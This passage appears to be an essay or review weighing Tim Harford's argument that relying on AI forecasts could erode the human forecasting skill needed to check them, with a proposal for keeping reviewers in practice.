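Harford also values forecasting for the thinking it requires. He compares an AI forecast to an essay written by a language model. However good the essay is, the person who asked for it has missed the experience of drafting it. Likewise, a scenario-planning exercise makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together, which may be worth more to them than the resulting document.

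If people stop forecasting, they may lose the skill they need to check an AI. This is plausible, but Harford supports it only with an analogy and gives no evidence that forecasters have lost skill by using AI. He cites research by Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. That suggests people gain something by forecasting, but it doesn't show how quickly they would lose accuracy if they stopped.

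Cheaper AI forecasts could reduce the number of skilled human forecasters sooner than lack of practice does. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars to answer a question that an AI forecaster answered for $8. If clients stop paying for human forecasts, fewer people will spend years learning to make them.

Good overseers would also become harder to identify. Metaculus and Good Judgment choose people largely by their forecasting records, but a record built with AI help may mostly reflect how good the AI was. An organisation could avoid this by having its reviewers forecast a random tenth of its questions before they see the AI's answer. The reviewers would stay in practice, and the organisation would gradually learn which of them could still add information that the AI's forecasts lacked.
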